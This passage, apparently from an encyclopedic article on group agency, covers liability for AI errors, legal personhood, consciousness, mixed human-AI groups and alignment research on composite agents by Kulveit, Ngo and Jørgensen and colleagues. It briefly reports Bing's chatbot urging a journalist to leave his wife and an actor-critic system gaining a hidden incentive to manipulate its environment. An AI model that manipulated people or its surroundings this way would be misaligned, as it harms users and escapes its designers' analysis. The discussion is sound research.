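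According to the comment, strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, is unfair if nobody is fully responsible for the missed cancers, because it makes someone answer for more than they did. Board members have at least agreed to a legal role in a company they help to make up, but nobody has that relation to the diagnostic system. The only plausible arrangement is the existing one, in which those who agreed to be responsible for a company answer for what it produces. That arrangement rests on an independent case for group responsibility, so the comment concludes that AI needs no special rule.

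This weakens List's argument only a little, because he makes that independent case himself. Making the diagnostic company pay isn't obviously unfair either, since it chose to use the system, earns money from it and can insure against its errors. Paying the ten patients wouldn't imply that the company deserved blame. The comment is right, though, that a transfer closes a gap in compensation without finding anyone more to blame. For compensation alone, it suggests no-fault insurance, which would also pay all ten patients. But unless premiums rose with the error rate, the company would have less reason to keep testing its system.

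Now suppose that several hospitals had each reported a missed cancer to the company, but nobody there had connected the reports. No employee did much wrong, but the company had the information and could have suspended the system. This resembles the ferry case, and blaming the company closes the responsibility gap without treating the software as a moral agent. List needs to hold AI systems responsible only for errors that a doctor would be culpable for and that neither the company nor anyone in it could reasonably have prevented, and nobody knows how common such errors are.

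### Rights and consciousness

An entity that has to pay compensation needs some legal standing, if only to own money. List and Pettit count a group agent as a person if it can function as one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means giving its word to others, claiming to speak for what it thinks and wants, and living up to the expectations this creates. Companies do this whenever they sign and keep contracts. But List and Pettit don't conclude that companies should have the rights of human beings, because they think a group's rights depend on the interests of individuals.

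List calls the rights of group agents derivative. A university, for example, may own buildings and hire staff because this serves society, not because the university matters in itself. An AI system could acquire legal personhood on the same terms, though List suspected in 2021 that systems with limited autonomy did not warrant it. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring the status of "electronic persons" for sophisticated robots. Critics suspected manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility. List replies that legal personhood for AI would not excuse manufacturers, just as incorporation does not excuse directors.

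List thinks that an entity must be phenomenally conscious, or at least have the potential to be, to have rights for its own sake. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be that entity. If sophisticated agency were enough, a sufficiently capable company would deserve the same moral status as a person. Requiring consciousness excludes companies but includes babies and many animals.

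List (2018) argues in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that companies are not conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system integrates information. A mammal's cortex has massive, high-bandwidth feedback between its parts, and a company's structure has nothing comparable. List describes his argument as tentative. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had earlier argued that materialists should accept that the United States is probably conscious.

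Conventional computers also lack this kind of integration, but List thinks that future brain-like hardware might have it. He also mentions computer simulations of the human brain as a possible route to consciousness, which fits badly with his premise that consciousness requires physical integration. Even an accurate simulation would lack that integration if it ran on ordinary chips. If an accurate simulation is enough for consciousness, the physical structure of companies and computers is a weaker reason to deny that they are conscious.

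Some philosophers question whether groups can be responsible without having moral rights. Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best argument that groups can be blameworthy also casts doubt on the usual view that they have no moral rights.

### Legal agency without moral agency

Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency. He also distinguishes individual from collective agency and human from non-human agency, and combining the three distinctions gives eight types.

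| Type of agency | Example | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | A legally competent adult | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation in law | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for its past | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
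| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation as a moral agent | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system in law | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie doubts that any AI system is a moral agent. But he suggests that the law might recognise some systems as legal agents, whose actions can create or change rights and duties, when nobody can adequately trace their behaviour to a human decision. This would add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers without replacing it.

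His complaint that List is concerned mainly with moral agency is only partly fair, since List distinguishes legal from moral personhood. List also acknowledges a referee's suggestion that negligence law could cover AI systems that are not moral agents, because negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard. The diagnostic company would then be liable for its system's unreasonable errors much as an employer is for an employee's. That seems simpler than making the system a legal agent, which would require deciding what duties it could bear and what should happen when it breaks them.

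Besides fines and compensation, blame is another way to hold someone responsible. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that List overlooks it. They ask whether blaming AI systems would be useful, rather than whether the systems deserve it. They doubt that blame could serve as retribution, because it is hard to see how it would harm something without experiences. But blame has other functions, such as changing future behaviour, and they conclude that there is some reason to extend it to AI. On this approach, it could make sense to blame a system that fails List's conditions for responsibility.

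### Groups that mix people and AI

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks what happens to a company's responsibility when AI agents take over some of its jobs. He thinks a company like Boeing can grasp moral matters because its human members can, and he assumes, as is common, that current and near-future AI systems cannot. On his account, a company that adds AI agents keeps this ability, since the remaining people can supply it. But the company is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply the ability to that action, which requires people in the right roles. Storrs-Fox also addressed the question in a July 2025 talk, "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", at the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* workshop.

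Storrs-Fox argues that we often can't instead blame the human members as a separate group, because they won't be a group agent. For example, a company's left-handed employees are not a group agent, because they have no goals or procedures of their own. They would not become one if AI replaced all the right-handed employees.

Suppose that at the diagnostic company one AI agent reads the hospitals' complaints and another decides whether to suspend the system, while people handle the contracts and accounts. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company may not be culpable for failing to suspend the system, even though many of its employees know right from wrong. List would ask only whether the company as a whole responds to moral reasons, by whatever mechanism. List and Storrs-Fox would agree about this company if its AI agents could not respond to moral reasons, but disagree if the agents could respond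 to them without anything Storrs-Fox would call a moral grasp.

Storrs-Fox also thinks mixed groups can close responsibility gaps, because a suitably organised group can answer for what an AI agent does as its member. He thinks this will often be a reason to require AI agents to act only as members of such groups. His view also makes List's liability transfer more demanding. A company that has left the relevant decisions to software can still compensate the ten patients, but it may be no more fit to bear blame than the software is. Before accepting the transfer, a regulator would have to examine how the company makes decisions as well as how well its system works.

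## Agents made of agents in AI alignment research

A company that hands most of its work to AI agents might come to pursue goals that none of those agents has. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about this. They also worry that a single AI system may contain parts with conflicting goals. Much of their work resembles List and Pettit's, but only some of it draws on *Group Agency*.

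*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI here means AI about as capable as a person, and superintelligence means AI more capable than large human organisations. On one route, many AGI agents combine into "group agents" such as fully automated corporations. Genewein and colleagues cite List and Pettit's book for the idea that such a corporation could have beliefs and goals distinct from its members'. They also expect it to solve problems that no single member could.

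The book supports the idea that a group's attitudes can be distinct from its members', but a group can hold a view that few of its members share without being any cleverer than they are. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a collection of similar language models gains by working together. If copies of one model saw the same evidence and voted alike, the group's view on every question would be each copy's view. Genewein and colleagues also imagine an AGI chief executive who talks to every employee directly. If that executive decided everything, Pettit's concession about dictatorial groups would apply, and the company might be better described as one agent with many helpers.

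Two other papers draw on the book. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) quotes its definition of an agent and notes that many AI systems seem to qualify immediately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, cite it as philosophical background to a mathematical test of when several agents count as one. Jan Kulveit's 2022 and 2024 posts on hierarchical agency do not mention the book, and neither does Richard Ngo's proposal for coalitional agency. Ngo traces his core idea to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986).

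### Kulveit's hierarchical agency

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit founded at Charles University in Prague, announced in 2022 that it would study agents composed of other agents. Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for cases where it is useful to take the intentional stance towards both a whole (the superagent) and its parts (the subagents), such as a company and its employees. Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two companies, and the group wants a "vertical game theory" for relations between levels.

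Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, sets three requirements for such a theory:

- Superagents and subagents must be the same type of mathematical object, so that a superagent can itself be part of something larger. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail.
- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and superagents that gain agency at their subagents' expense.
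- The objects must represent intentionality, meaning something like beliefs and goals. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, represent actions better than goals.

Kulveit complains that social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, describes only upward influence, from members to the group. It can model how employees' wishes become company policy, but it can't easily express a company's wish for more loyal employees. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he gives the example of a cult. The members approve of what they are doing, and their goals match the cult's, so comparing the two reveals no conflict. Yet the members seem to have lost agency to the cult. Influence does run both ways between a market and its traders, but Kulveit finds buying and selling too narrow a form of interaction.

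Kulveit worries about institutions gradually moving their thinking from people to AI. Companies and states now have practical reasons to treat people fairly well, because they depend on human thinking. If they no longer needed it, they could continue as agents while individual people lost their bargaining power. Kulveit compares this to states that live off oil or diamonds, which depend less on their citizens and, he thinks, tend to be less democratic. Filan raised Norway and Australia as exceptions, and Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions before they became rich from resources. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether people have protections before institutions automate.

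One commenter on the group's announcement objected that aligning a single AI with its developers is vastly harder and more dangerous than any of the other problems. Kulveit thinks conflicts between parts arise even with a single AI and its developers. In one conversation, Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to convince a journalist to leave his wife. Kulveit accepts that this was a failure, but points out that Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging and that the journalist got a famous story. When instructions conflict and nobody has specified how to resolve the conflict, almost any behaviour satisfies some of them.

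### List and Pettit's theory by Kulveit's standards

Neither Kulveit nor List and Pettit make the following comparison. List and Pettit's theory clearly meets the intentionality requirement, since it defines group agents as having beliefs and goals.

It also does better on sameness of type than Kulveit's remark about contracts suggests. A rule for judgment aggregation turns several sets of judgments into another set on the same propositions, which can then be an input at the next level up. Suppose three departments hold the views of A, B and C in the original example. If a board takes a majority vote among them, it faces the discursive dilemma again, and the impossibility theorem applies to departments as well as to people.

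List and Pettit's theory is harder to extend downwards, to the parts of a person, because they start from individual human beings and reject the picture of a person as an arena for several voices. Kulveit, by contrast, thinks of his own mind as having parts with different desires, and he doesn't want to treat the agents at any one level as the only real ones.

The weak point of List and Pettit's aggregation framework is its expressiveness. A company could judge that its employees should be more loyal, if somebody put that proposition on the agenda. But aggregation takes the members' attitudes as given, so it cannot represent the company's efforts to change them. The book discusses such influence only informally, for instance in its remarks on members' desire for esteem.

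Kulveit hopes for a theory that can express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. The chapter on members' control comes closest to this concern. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it requires groups to respect their members' rights and freedoms. On a matter that is a member's own to decide, the group must accept what that member accepts and reject what that member rejects. This requirement captures part of the kindness Kulveit has in mind.

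Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that under plausible conditions, granting such control to more than one person conflicts with the principle that a group should accept whatever all its members accept. Suppose B and C run a shop, and each has the right to decide whether to take a holiday in August. B thinks that B should go away and C should not, while C thinks the reverse. Respecting both rights commits the shop to the view that both should go, which contradicts their shared view that they should not both go. Dietrich and List also show that the conflict disappears when the members' judgments or rights meet special conditions.

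The cult also satisfies the control requirement, because members who have come to want only what the cult wants get their way on everything, including their private affairs. Objecting to the cult would require a standard for how people form their judgments, which the control requirement doesn't include.

Automation raises a further difficulty, because the requirement protects only members. If AI agents replace a company's staff, those people are no longer members. The citizens of an automated state might remain members, but they would still need some reason to expect the state to honour their rights once it could function without them.

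### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, proposes modelling every agent as a coalition of cooperating and competing subagents, which are themselves coalitions. One of his starting points is the expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. If several of these agents merge into one, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that the new agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs, given assumptions that look reasonable.

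Ngo's example is a merger between Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Suppose there are ten cakes, and the merged agent gives Alice's utility weight *w* and Bob's weight 1 − *w*. If Alice gets *x* cakes, its utility is *wx* + (1 − *w*)(10 − *x*). This is highest when Alice gets all ten cakes if *w* is above one half, and when Bob gets them all if *w* is below one half. At exactly one half, every division scores five, so the merged agent is indifferent between them, and the smallest inducement could lead it to give everything to Alice or to Bob. No weighting makes it prefer an equal split. Alice and Bob could agree to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also be tempted to break the agreement.

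Ngo would rather have subagents adopt an incentive-compatible procedure, such as letting Alice cut the cake and Bob choose a piece. If only size matters, Alice does best by cutting evenly, and neither has to trust what the other says about their preferences. The method is less secure for a cake with icing, because Alice could exploit what she knows about Bob's tastes. The subagents could also each control one type of decision, or draw lots over who decides. Ngo thinks they should bargain over such procedures because they can't foresee every decision they will face.

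List and Pettit also want procedures to be incentive-compatible, but they want the result to be an agent, and "I cut, you choose" has no beliefs or goals. Ngo sees the same problem. His solution draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as predictions an agent makes come true instead of revising them. He would combine three mechanisms:

- In a prediction market, subagents bet on what will happen, and the prices serve as the whole agent's beliefs. Anyone who notices an inconsistency between prices can profit by trading on it.
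- In an auction, subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. They have no reason to exaggerate a plan's value, because a rational subagent won't bid more than it expects to earn.
- Subagents vote on values, because no later event reveals which values were correct. Ngo suggests drawing one ballot at random, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. These chances serve as the agent's goals.

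He conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this, but he has no proof and calls the work tentative.

Using probabilities removes part of List and Pettit's difficulty. In their three-member example, two thirds of the group accept p, two thirds accept q and one third accept "p and q". These figures are consistent as probabilities, although majority voting on each question would produce inconsistent verdicts. The difficulty returns when the group has to give yes-or-no answers. If it drew a separate random ballot for each of the three questions, its answers would contradict one another in 13 cases out of 27. Drawing a single ballot to settle all three would keep the answers consistent, but would make one member a temporary dictator.

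Critics of Ngo's proposal argue that merging agents should reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, since otherwise they would all prefer a different merger. They say a single utility maximiser achieves such outcomes, though sometimes a coin toss must first decide which maximiser to create. If each extra cake mattered less to Alice and Bob than the last, a weighted sum of their utilities would favour sharing. Even without this diminishing value, they might both gain from an agent that gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. Suppose their budget buys ten cakes if they share equally, but twelve if all go to the cheaper person, who is equally likely to be either. Each would get five cakes by sharing, but an average of six under the other arrangement.

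Ngo accepts this for idealised bargaining but thinks it fails otherwise. Alice and Bob would have reason to lie about how much it costs to supply them. If Bob learned that he would never get any more cake, he would want to abandon the deal. One of Alice's allies could also sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her.

The critics are right that the cake example depends heavily on its unusual preferences. Ngo's point about lying is stronger because it applies whatever people's preferences are. Moen raised the same problem about group members who misreport their beliefs. It shows that agents who can't trust each other may have to settle for less than the ideal merger. AI agents that could inspect one another's workings might not have this problem, and that would strengthen the case for a single maximiser.

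### A test for collective agency

Jørgensen and colleagues want to detect when several simple AI systems have inadvertently formed a superagent with goals and capabilities of its own. Under their behavioural definition, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a part of a system whose policy is always the best one for some utility function, no matter how the rest of the system changes. A rock would pass this test with a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour varies with its circumstances. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model, with a single agent in place of the members, gives the same predictions as the detailed model. The predictions must also agree when an experimenter intervenes,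 for example by changing the rewards. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, parts whose policies never respond to anything cannot form a non-trivial agent.

A shared goal is not enough for collective agency. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
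| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model then makes the wrong prediction. It works if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had criticised List and Pettit for neglecting a similar contrast, between members who ask "What should I do?" and members who ask "What should we do as a group?"

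The main AI example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each action and aims only to be accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward and aims only for a high prediction. Suppose one action earns a reward 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. An ideal critic predicts these rates, and the actor picks the second action. If the rates are swapped, the critic changes its predictions to match and the actor picks the first. The pair therefore behaves like one agent that maximises the real reward, although neither part has that goal. This matters for safety because the combined system has an incentive to manipulate its environment that a standard analysis of the parts doesn't find in either one.

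Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The researchers reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new votes. They then tried to predict the results with a model that treats each country as one agent with its own utility function. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences alter the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new ones. As a baseline, they predicted that the interventions would change nothing.

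| Voting rule | Model's error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises its citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

A perfect country-level model must exist for the rule with payments, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the form the model assumes. The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Random choice resembles the ballot Ngo favours, but its failure here is only weak evidence against his view. The model predicted one pollution level per country, which depends heavily on whose turn it is to decide, whereas Ngo would treat the probabilities themselves as the group's goal.

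The good results are weaker evidence of agency than they look. Any five pollution levels would be the rational outcome under some set of country preferences, and the network could assign new preferences for every intervention, using data on all 1,000 citizens. Its success on new cases shows that the votes follow a rule it can learn, but votes can follow such a rule without the country pursuing a goal. The best argument for realism about group agents was that group-level descriptions need less information, and the experiment does not show this either.

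The behavioural definition leaves out much of what List and Pettit require. A group meets it by acting as if it had a goal, whether or not anything in the group represents facts or goals. Jørgensen and colleagues say they do not take it to cover the whole concept of agency. It also doesn't require lasting procedures that members knowingly go along with, whereas List and Pettit think groups typically form when people jointly intend to pursue a shared goal. Leaving out this requirement is useful for safety research, because AI agents that drifted into acting as one would have no such intention and perhaps no written rules to inspect.

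The simulation also doesn't test whether a group's judgments on connected questions are consistent. Each simulated country votes on a single number, so its votes cannot contradict one another. A harder test would have citizens vote separately on industrial output, pollution per unit of output and total pollution, where any two answers determine the third.
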